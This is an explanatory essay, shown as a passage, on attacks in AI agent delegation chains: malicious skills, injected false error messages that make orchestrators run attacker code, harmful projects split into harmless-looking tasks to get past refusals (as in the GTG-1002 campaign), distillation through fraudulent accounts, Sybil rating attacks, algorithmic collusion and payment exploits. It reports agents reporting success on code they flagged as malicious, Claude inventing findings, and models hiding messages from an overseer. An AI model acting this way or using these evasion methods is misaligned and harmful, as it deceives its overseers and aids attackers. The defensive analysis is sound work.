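The true number is probably higher, because each run could last at most 60 seconds and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that raised no suspicion at the start. A skill that waits for a date or an unusual input could have gone undetected, so the study is least informative about backdoors. It also does not cover resource exhaustion, which is not among the six behaviours the researchers used to define a malicious skill.

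The malicious skills in this audit tended to follow one of two strategies. Some stole credentials by running code, and others manipulated the agent through written instructions. Skills that did one were less likely to do the other, which suggests different attackers or at least different aims.

The much higher proportions on ClawHub reflect a few busy attackers. Antiy CERT traced its 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. In the audit by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a single actor was behind 54.1 per cent of the confirmed cases. The count can therefore double in a day if one person runs a script, or halve after one round of deletions. Unit 42 also cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security company, that about 17 per cent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. None of these percentages is a good measure of how likely an unknown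 publisher is to be dishonest.

Koi and Antiy both sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise such threats, but the campaign is well established. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a separate group, OpenSourceMalware, also flagged the campaign and found that all the skills used the same attacker-controlled servers. Koi's later figure of 824 covers every malicious skill it found, although Zou and colleagues attribute all of them to ClawHavoc.

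The number of victims is much less certain. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills still online, with 14,285 downloads between them. A download doesn't show that anyone then installed the fake helper program, and some downloads may have come from researchers.

Unlike a hired agent, a skill's publisher also never learns which task the skill will serve, so it has to look for things most users have, such as passwords. C would know that it was cleaning a market report and for whom, so it could tailor the sabotage. The skill audits show that attackers exploit trust in strangers' work, but the audits probably understate how precisely a malicious delegatee could target an attack.

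### False reports that lead to hostile code

A delegator also depends on its delegatees for status reports, and a false report can be as damaging as a false result. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for building teams of agents. In a typical team, an orchestrator assigns work to agents that browse the web, read files, write code or run it.

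All the agents in these experiments were honest. The researchers planted malicious text, disguised as an error message, in a file or web page. The agent that read it reported the supposed error to the orchestrator, which took the error as real and tried to fix it by having an agent run the attacker's code. Running the code would have given the attacker control of the machine, but the researchers replaced that last step with a harmless signal so they could count successes.

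In the main web-page version, the attack succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of trials, depending on the framework and how it organised the team. Each pairing of a model with a type of team had 60 trials, covering two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error message. The averages are a little uncertain because they don't match the results for individual models. For one AutoGen set-up, the reported average is 58 per cent, but the rates for its four models average about 77 per cent. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded in at most 1 per cent of trials.

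Caution in individual models gave little protection. Asked directly to run this kind of code, GPT-4o refused in 72 per cent of cases and never carried out the request, but teams built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58 to 90 per cent of trials when the attack came through a web page. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had it run. In another run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some with a note that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it.

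The experiments show what a malicious delegatee could achieve, although they did not include one. If C can write the false error message itself, it does not need to lure B to a web page. Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which several generations of models have since replaced, so their success rates are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The underlying difficulty is less likely to have disappeared, because an orchestrator is useful when it responds to reported problems, and it has to decide which reports to believe.

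### Teams with one faulty or hostile member

Experiments that do corrupt a member of the team are more reassuring. In a 2025 study, Huang and colleagues introduced mistakes into the work of individual agents, which they describe as clumsy or malicious. According to the summary of the results in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), performance fell by 5.5 per cent in teams with a hierarchy, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in teams with two other structures. Letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an agent to review messages recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

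*ResMAS* (2026) also found that, in its tests, a hierarchical team withstood faults better than a centralised one whose agents had the same instructions. Teams continued to perform much better than a single agent as the error rate rose. The faults in this experiment were errors at a set rate, but a saboteur can choose where to make errors.

In *Moon Survival* and *Lost at Sea*, two exercises from human team training, a group ranks salvaged items by how much they would help it survive. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, but the teams' results hardly suffered. The paper attributes this to the agents' tendency to seek consensus, which dilutes any extreme opinion. The same tendency prevents them from making full use of a member who is an expert. A ranking that is wrong from top to bottom is also easy to resist,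 and a saboteur that moved only one item might have had more success.

How members communicate also makes a difference. In *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026), one agent was compromised in each round, and it stuck to its earlier judgements and ignored what the others told it. Teams that went through a fixed number of rounds lost the most. The paper's own system, which can take an agent out of the discussion and bring it back later, lost the least, so an independent test would be welcome.

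These results differ from Triedman's partly because the researchers measured different things. The 5.5 per cent fall is in a team's average score, and an attacker who wants to run one program or change one figure can succeed without lowering that average much. The structure of the work also matters. The honest majority can outvote a saboteur in the survival exercises because every member considers the same question, but only C cleans the tables in the market-report chain, so the other agents have no versions of their own to set against C's.

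B could create such redundancy by hiring a second data-cleaner, D, and comparing the two sets of tables. This would roughly double the cost, but it would cover all 10,000 records and could expose even a single false figure, which random checks would almost certainly miss. The comparison would not reveal changes that C and D both made, so their agreement proves very little if they have the same owner, or run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

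## Malicious delegators: harmful orders, probing, extraction and false complaints

A delegatee usually has less information than a delegator. B can inspect the tables that C returns, whereas C sees only an instruction, some data and perhaps a customer's name. Tomašev and colleagues describe five attacks by malicious delegators, all of which exploit this difference. A delegator can order something harmful, probe for weak points, word a task to get past safety rules, copy the delegatee's abilities or complain falsely about good work.

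| Attack | What the delegator gains | What the delegatee can see |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful task delegation | Work it can't or won't do itself, and some distance from the act | The order, which may be openly harmful or only an innocent-looking part of a larger plan |
| Vulnerability probing | Knowledge of weak points for a later attack | Small, sometimes odd jobs, like those of a new customer trying out the service |
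| Injection or jailbreaking | Work the delegatee would normally refuse | The full text of the order, including any false story in it |
| Model extraction | A cheap copy of the delegatee's skills | Ordinary questions, which it answers as it should |
| Reputation sabotage | A weaker competitor, and perhaps a refund | Nothing unusual until the complaint arrives |

A filter on incoming orders has the most evidence to detect in jailbreaking, because the whole attack is in the text. It has little or nothing to detect in extraction and sabotage, because the delegatee does its normal job and the delegator causes the harm afterwards.

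Probing usually prepares for one of the other attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick to make Anthropic's model Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then ran a much larger extraction campaign using the tricks that had worked. A high refusal rate is weak protection against a delegator who can make thousands of attempts and needs only a few to succeed.

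### Why screening single tasks is not enough

The case against relying on a check of each task has three premises:

1. A delegator can split some harmful projects into parts that look harmless on their own.
2. Each delegatee sees only its own part.
3. Honest customers order the same parts.

A delegatee that judges each task in isolation must either accept parts of some harmful projects or refuse honest work, because it has to treat identical orders the same way. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 orders to merge two address lists come from people who plan to harass someone. If the orders look identical, the delegatee can refuse those 10 only by refusing the other 9,990 as well.

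Small clues in the wording are of limited help. If a screen catches 9 of the 10 harmful orders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, C turns away nine harassers and about 500 honest customers, so about 98 per cent of its refusals are mistakes.

The first premise seems to fail when a project contains a step that is harmful however the delegator words it. But the delegator can do that step alone or give it to a less careful agent, so the argument still holds if every careful delegatee gets a harmless part. The second premise is true of agents but not always of the companies that run them, since one company may receive all the parts. The third fails for unusual orders. Very few honest customers want the home addresses and daily routines of one company's staff, so a screen can refuse that order without turning many of them away. Screening single tasks is therefore still useful, though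 the argument shows that it is insufficient.

### An early experiment with combined models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests can still contribute to harm. They paired versions of Claude 3, which were strong for the time and refused nearly all the harmful requests, with weaker open models that refused less often. The Claude model received only harmless work, and the weaker model did the rest.

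In one test, models had to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43 per cent of 300 tasks. Alone, neither managed more than about 3 per cent, even when it did both halves of the split job. The gain therefore came from combining one model's skill with the other's compliance, rather than from splitting the job. In another test, with 130 hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded in 22 per cent of cases and the best single model in 11 per cent.

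GPT-4 judged these results and another model wrote the tasks, so both sets of figures could be quite inaccurate. The researchers judged a third test by hand, in which the goal was to produce explicit images. A pair of image generators succeeded in 14 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the type of scene, compared with at most 12 per cent for either one alone. Some of the weaker models were also less safe than the paper's title suggests. Mistral 7B wrote flawed programs in 24 per cent of cases on its own and in 50 per cent when combined with Claude 3 Opus.

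The percentages come from models that are now several generations old, but the reasoning is less dated. Since the strong model never produced anything harmful, training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not have helped, and Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse. They concede that a good jailbreak might have beaten their combinations on some tasks. But unlike a jailbreak, which a developer can in principle fix, a combination uses the strong model as its developer intended.

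### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main escalations.

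The campaign combined two of the five attacks. The operators had the work divided into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. They also lied about the purpose, claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Real testers order very similar tasks, so Claude had little basis for telling the spies from real testers by any single order.

But all of this work passed through one company, Anthropic, which could see many orders together and eventually detected a pattern of sustained activity that no single order revealed. By then, some intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

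The operators also had to check everything their delegatee, Claude, reported, just as B has to check C's tables. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen logins that didn't work. In November 2025, Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle can't have been very large, because by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

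Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic alone, which sees only the use of its own models and recommends those models for defence. However, the account is unflattering to Anthropic's safeguards, which makes outright exaggeration less likely. The campaign was also not an isolated case, as Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure does not show how many attackers it missed.

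### Watching accounts, asking for context and refusing whole classes of work

One reply to the combination argument is to watch all of a customer's orders together, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but delegators can spread the work across several models. Anthropic describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI personas as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the conversations, a smaller model from another developer suggested replies for hired workers to send, and a third model made the pictures. The instructions given to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

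An account also may not show who is really giving the orders. In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, and their orders would have appeared under somebody else's name.

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy, since a provider can connect orders only if it keeps and analyses them. For sensitive biology, Anthropic argues that safe access requires retaining some data and knowing the user's identity and institution. Its own report describes some of what a provider can see, including surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database, both uploaded by people who thought they were using a different company's model. A provider that can detect spies this way can also read the files of a law firm or a hospital. If providers pooled their records, they could catch a scheme like the dating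 apps more easily, but more companies would hold each customer's data.

C could instead ask what a task is for, but attackers lie, as GTG-1002 shows. True answers can also mislead. One member of a criminal group claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two companies the group had broken into and extorted. If C had asked this person for proof of legitimate security work, the proof might have been genuine and reassuring.

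Honest customers may also have good reasons not to explain why they want a task done. The firm in the market-report example may not want C to know which market it plans to enter. To guard against a malicious C, A and B should tell it as little as possible, and Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks which need little context are easier to give to less trusted agents. But this conflicts with C's defence against malicious delegators, because the less C knows, the less likely it is to recognise a harmful project. A third party could check the purpose and vouch for it to C without revealing it, though that party would then hold many companies' secret plans.

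Refusing whole classes of work requires no knowledge of the customer. It can protect the model that refuses, but it can also move the problem to other models. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because of that model's stronger safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

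Such a rule mostly hurts honest customers. Security teams need many of the same skills as attackers, and Anthropic's own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 data. The same problem arises in biology. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The usual compromise is to let approved users do what the public version blocks, but then somebody has to check who the users are, which brings back the privacy problem.

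Of the three replies, monitoring accounts has the best record, and it fails mainly when nobody sees enough of the project. None of the three refutes the modest form of the combination argument.

### Extraction through false accounts

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies regularly use this standard technique to make smaller versions of their own products. It becomes extraction, as Tomašev and colleagues use the term, when someone copies a delegatee's abilities without permission while posing as a normal customer.

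In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Anthropic's September report added further campaigns. All the counts in the table are Anthropic's, and the daily averages are those counts divided by the number of days.

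| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | over 16 million | unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
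| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't simply be added together.

These campaigns are much less conspicuous in the activity of a single account. The almost 25,000 accounts that the June letter attributes to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy person could manage by hand. A request for a careful data analysis also looks ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Even then, other traffic may obscure the pattern. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction with unrelated customers' requests.

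Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. Outsiders can't check much of this because the evidence is mostly in Anthropic's own logs. Others have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest outputs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an 8 September advisory in which American security agencies accused six companies.

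The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when it covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejects the American government's allegations as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones.

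That last point is true, and Anthropic says much the same, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and has used the cases to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Somebody probably did harvest Claude's outputs on a very large scale, since several accusers describe the same behaviour, although they are all American and some share information. The attribution to particular companies is still an allegation. It is even less clear how much the copied outputs improved the rivals' models, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

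Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model and kept some of them for training. If so, Moonshot was a malicious delegator towards Anthropic and also a delegatee that passed its own customers' data to a third party without telling them.

Extraction is hard to defend against because the delegator steals the same answers it ordered, and an answer good enough for a customer is usually good enough to train on. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the transcripts less useful for copying the model but also tells honest customers less about how it reached an answer. Anthropic can also require suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and it bans those that don't.

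### A worked example of false complaints

Suppose C has completed 95 of 100 jobs successfully, and a marketplace displays a 95 per cent success rate. A competitor hires C for 50 more jobs. C does all of them well, but the competitor reports every one as a failure. C's record is now 95 out of 150, or 63 per cent. With honest reports it would have been 145 out of 150, or 97 per cent.

C would need 950 successes in a row to return to 95 per cent. If it keeps failing one job in twenty, as before, it would need 800 more jobs just to reach 90 per cent, and customers may not offer it that many.

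Some safety measures would make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues propose spending limits and compulsory oversight for agents with low reputations, and they want a sudden fall in an agent's score to cancel its access rights immediately. Cancelling access makes sense if somebody has hijacked C, but it would also let a competitor interrupt C's work for honest customers by filing complaints.

A marketplace would probably notice 50 failures in a row, because an agent with C's record would practically never produce them by chance. It still wouldn't know whether the competitor was lying or C had broken down. A more patient saboteur would complain about only 5 of the 50 jobs. An honest agent that fails one job in twenty has at least five failures in 50 jobs about 10 per cent of the time, so the complaints prove nothing. C's score would be 93 per cent instead of 97, so it would lose every customer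 who requires at least 95.

How much this costs the competitor depends on the rules. If a complaint brings an automatic refund, the sabotage costs nothing and the competitor keeps 50 sets of clean tables. Tomašev and colleagues require a matching deposit for a dispute, which makes lying riskier if C can prove its work was good. C can prove this for a program that passes tests both sides agreed on beforehand, but it is much harder to prove for a judgement about which market looks promising. If complaints made after the dispute period need no deposit, the competitor can avoid the deposit by waiting until then.

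The marketplace could weight each job by its price. If C's first 100 jobs were worth €200 each and the competitor complains about 50 jobs worth €1 each, C's success rate falls only from 95 to 94.8 per cent. The competitor would have to order €10,000 of work to do the original damage. But a genuine complaint from a small customer would hardly count either. Counting each customer only once would also weaken the attack, but the competitor could get around this by creating many false identities.

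Another option is to replace the single score with signed receipts from individual customers, each confirming a particular job. The competitor could refuse to sign for its 50 jobs, but it couldn't take away the 95 receipts C already had. This protects C quite well, but it also protects bad agents, because the receipts don't show how many customers declined to sign.

There is little evidence about this attack among AI agents, which rarely work for strangers yet.

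### Who is to blame when an honest agent obeys

Tomašev and colleagues propose a chain of liability in which A recovers a loss from B, and B from C. This works for bad results but poorly for harmful orders. If the firm wants the home addresses of a competitor's staff and gets them, it has no complaint, so C recovers its deposit and may receive an excellent rating. The people whose addresses C compiled have no contract with anyone in the chain, so without intervention from outside the market, C benefits from obeying.

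Tomašev and colleagues also worry that a trustworthy agent could unfairly lose its reputation because a person gave it malicious instructions. They want audits to distinguish failures of execution from malicious orders, and agents to question or refuse suspicious requests. These two demands are compatible only if audits also consider whether the agent could have noticed that an order was malicious.

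On that standard, most of the blame falls on the firm, which knew the purpose. B's owner deserves some of it if B accepted an order that named the competitor and asked for its employees' home addresses, since the wording alone was suspicious. C's owner deserves little or none if C merged two unlabelled lists. An agent can't pay damages, so in practice an owner or an insurer has to.

This standard rewards ignorance, because an owner could avoid blame by making sure that an agent never asks what its work is for. A minimum duty to check would reduce that temptation, at least for sensitive work such as compiling personal data. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for financial and health tasks, with verification steps that no agent may skip to save time or money.

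They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a long delegation chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the human who started it for new authority. A firebreak helps when an order has drifted from what the human wanted, but it won't stop a human who intended the harm and confirms the order. The confirmation would at least leave a record, making it harder for them to claim later that the agents had misunderstood.

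A chain can also put the blame on a person who had little control. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An employee who has to approve hundreds of orders from agents each day might be in this position. The hired workers in the dating-app case, who were paid per message and chose from three replies that a model had written, may have been too. Some of them may have understood the scheme, but the studio designed it and decided what its customers would believe.

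## Fake identities, collusion, planted content and payment exploits

Counting each customer only once limits the harm from one competitor's false complaints, as long as the marketplace can tell customers apart. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, so the marketplace can't tell them apart. This is easy with software agents because an owner can copy one in seconds and register each copy under a different name. Traupman mentions two common obstacles that websites have used to try to slow mass registration, a computing task and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs). A CAPTCHA is of little use in an agent market because the honest members are also programs.

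### Why one owner can pass as many agents

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is the standard analysis of fake identities in networks of computers that do work for one another. These networks give the same task to several machines so that one bad machine does little damage. This precaution fails if the machines are all one machine under several names.

Douceur asked whether members could prevent this without a trusted authority to certify who is who. Two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. He proved four limits on such tests:

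- An attacker with 60 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 60 members.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members, because one computer can solve the puzzles one after another.
- If existing members can vouch for newcomers and 50 vouchers are enough, 50 false members can admit any number of others.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker gets several identities. With 1,000 honest members and 50 vouchers required, it can get 20, by presenting a different identity to each group of 50.

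The first limit is an especially difficult problem for agents because some owners have a laptop and others have a data centre. If a test is easy enough for a laptop to pass, a data centre can pass it under thousands of identities. Douceur concluded that a large network cannot realistically meet the conditions needed to do without an authority.

Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a cryptographic identifier and sign its messages with it. A signature proves that two messages came from the same identifier, but not that two identifiers have different owners. This exposes one of their methods for checking work to Sybil attacks. In this method, several agents check the same result, and those who gave the majority's answer share a reward. An owner who controls most of the checkers can choose the majority answer and be rewarded for it.

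### A rating attack in numbers

Suppose 40 honest customers each rate agent C at 0.9 out of 1. A competitor then adds 60 fake customers who each rate it at 0.1. C's average rating falls from 0.9 to (40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.42, so an excellent agent now looks worse than mediocre.

The marketplace could display the median instead. With 20 false raters, the average falls to 0.63 but the median stays at 0.9. But with 60, the median falls to 0.1, much lower than the average. The median protects C only while honest raters outnumber false ones.

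A fee for each identity makes the attack more expensive, but it also drives away honest customers who buy too rarely to justify paying it. With fewer honest raters, the attacker needs fewer false ones to get the same result.

| Fee per identity | Honest raters who remain | False raters needed for an average of 0.42 | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | €0 |
| €10 | 40 | 60 | €600 |
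| €10 | 20 | 30 | €300 |
| €50 | 4 | 6 | €300 |

The last two rows are assumptions about how customers would react, but they show why a higher fee isn't necessarily safer. The fee also shuts out legitimate users before attackers. An occasional buyer or a small operator in a poor country may not pay €50, while a competitor with a marketing budget can easily afford €300.

The marketplace could also accept ratings only from customers who have paid for a job. This works better against slander than against self-praise. To slander C, the competitor has to hire C for each false rating, at perhaps €200 a job. To praise its own agent, it pays itself and loses only the marketplace's commission, or €10 at 5 per cent.

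### Ratings that false identities can't improve

According to Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric method of calculating ratings can be immune to false identities, but that some asymmetric methods are.

A symmetric method scores members using only the pattern of who rated whom, not their identities. An attacker can exploit this by copying the whole network with false identities, including a double of its best-rated member. The method must give the double the same score as the original.

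One asymmetric method, "maximum flow", calculates trust from a single member's point of view. Trust flows from that member through a chain of acquaintances, and no link can carry more trust than one member has placed in the next. Suppose B trusts D up to 5 points, D trusts C up to 2, and nobody else trusts C. C's owner can create 1,000 identities that praise one another, but B's score for any of them can't exceed 2, because all their trust must pass through D's link to C.

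Stannat and colleagues point out that this guarantee is limited, because each false identity can still have a respectable score and the owner benefits from all of them together. If B does a small favour for anyone who scores 2, C's owner can collect that favour 1,000 times. They therefore propose a different standard, under which the attacker's total gain can't exceed a fixed multiple of the honest work it has contributed.

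This protection puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because even an excellent agent gets a score of zero if it has no link to B's acquaintances. Two customers may also see different scores for the same agent. Yang and colleagues expect future directories to rank agents by reputation and by how often their cooperation succeeds. If such a ranking treats all members alike, the negative result applies to it. The operator could start from a few members it already trusts, but those members would have great influence.

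A later result is more hopeful. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a strong proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. Christiano observes that many existing systems instead rely on secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious.

### Collusion and honest coordination

B benefits when two data-cleaning agents agree on a date format, but pays more when they agree on what to charge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion in general as secretive cooperation at the expense of somebody else. For AI it uses the broader concept of unwanted cooperation, which also covers agents that were never meant to compete. In this broader sense, C and the model that checks its tables would be colluding if that model let errors through.

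Identity checks don't prevent collusion, because the colluding agents may have different owners who all register honestly.

The best evidence from a real market predates today's agents. In 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that sets prices using competitors' prices, past prices and the weather. Hammond and colleagues report a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise would cost the driver about 2 cents more per litre.

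Hammond and colleagues think the figures strongly suggest that the algorithms learned to collude, but better forecasts of demand could also have raised margins. The larger effect with two competitors fits collusion, since it is easier to coordinate with one rival than with several, but it isn't conclusive evidence.

High prices alone don't prove collusion either. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used simple pricing programs that reacted to each other's prices until both copies of a biology textbook were listed at $24 million. Neither seller stood to gain, because no customer would pay that price.

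### Collusion without a message or an intention

Agents can keep prices high without communicating if each can see and react to the other's prices. Suppose C and D split ten jobs a day evenly, and each job costs €80 to do. Each makes a daily profit of €100 if they compete the price down to €100, and €350 if they both charge €150.

C could drop its price to €149 and take all ten jobs. It would then earn €690 a day, €340 more than before, until D responded. Once both prices fell to €100, C would earn €250 a day less than it did at the high price.

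If D checks prices once a week, C gains €2,380 before D reacts, and almost ten days of lower earnings then cancel out that gain. If D checks every minute, C gains only 24 cents. Price cuts are therefore unprofitable when rivals react fast enough, and a program that learns by trial and error can discover this without being told to collude. Hammond and colleagues cite simulations in which independent learning algorithms learned to collude in simple markets.

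This counts as collusion if the definition is based on effects, since the customer pays €150 either way, but not if it requires an agreement. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing laws may not cover such cases. Two agents built on the same model might even choose the same high price independently, without watching each other.

Agents that do communicate can hide their messages. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, one model had to conceal a message in harmless-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would miss it. GPT-4 succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts, GPT-3.5 in 18 per cent and the much older GPT-2 in none. Success rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The models were told to hide messages, so the experiment does not show how often they would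 choose to.

Few remedies have much evidence to support them. Hammond and colleagues mention research in which larger minimum price steps hindered collusion. They also suggest rewording agents' messages without changing their meaning, which might destroy hidden content, although text watermarks have proved surprisingly resistant to rewording. The example of C and D suggests that publishing prices more slowly would also help, but this would make it harder for customers to compare offers.

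### Traps in the places agents read

An agent trap, such as a web page with hidden instructions, hijacks only the agents that visit it, so deleting the page prevents further cases. A prompt virus also makes hijacked agents send its text to other agents, so it can keep spreading after the page is deleted.

A trap can look like a virus when an agent spreads it by accident, as when C unknowingly copies a malicious line into its tables and B obeys it. The line contains no instruction to spread, so it will go no further unless another agent happens to copy it.

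An attacker who plants a trap in a marketplace knows that the agents reading it are there to spend money, whereas on the open web an attacker usually doesn't know which agents will come by or what they can do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The data were synthetic, and the larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

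In the manipulation tests, some businesses had dishonest descriptions. Three versions used familiar advertising tricks, namely invented awards, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. Two others contained prompt injections, one plain and one that claimed an emergency. The researchers compared the number of payments these businesses received, out of a possible three, with the number for honest descriptions.

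Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five tactics almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, with averages typically below 1, though Gemini's average was 1.6 when the restaurant descriptions included the emergency injection. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse and often sent all their payments to the manipulator when exposed to the injections. The two open models were also particularly easy to fool with false claims about awards and popularity.

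Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the gap between them still matters to anyone running a market. Customers may choose cheap, small models for routine purchases, and a trap only needs to work on some of them.

### Influence without a trap

The same experiment also found weaknesses that businesses could exploit without deception. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. In its best result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses could gain more by answering quickly than by improving their prices or quality.

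That conclusion may be a little too strong. A related test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a search list used three identical businesses. If the offers in the timing test were also identical, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one. Agents might wait longer when later offers can be much better.

More choice also led to worse purchases. Bansal and colleagues found that consumer welfare, the value of what customers received minus what they paid, fell when searches returned 100 businesses instead of three. The drop was 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

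A Sybil attacker could plausibly exploit both weaknesses by filling the search results with its own sellers and having them all answer within a second. Many customers would then accept one of its offers without seeing anyone else's, even if every offer were truthful. The extra businesses in this test were not false identities. The experiment also can't show whether ratings would prevent such an attack, because agents in this market didn't learn from earlier transactions.

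### Flaws in escrow and auctions

Protocol exploitation takes advantage of errors in the software that handles payments or assigns tasks. Unlike a trap, it doesn't have to fool a language model. Tomašev and colleagues propose holding payments in escrow with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release money when certain conditions are met. They also name two weaknesses of such systems.

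The first is reentrancy, in which a program accepts a new request before it has finished the previous one. Suppose an escrow program holds €10,000 for 50 jobs, and C has earned €200. A badly written program might proceed in this order:

1. It checks its records and finds that it owes C €200.
2. It sends C the money.
3. It records that it has paid C.

On some blockchains, the recipient of a payment can be a program that runs as soon as the money arrives. C's program can then request its fee again, between the second and third steps. The records still show a debt of €200, so the escrow program pays again. C can repeat this until all €10,000 is gone, including the other 49 payments, which belonged to agents unconnected to C.

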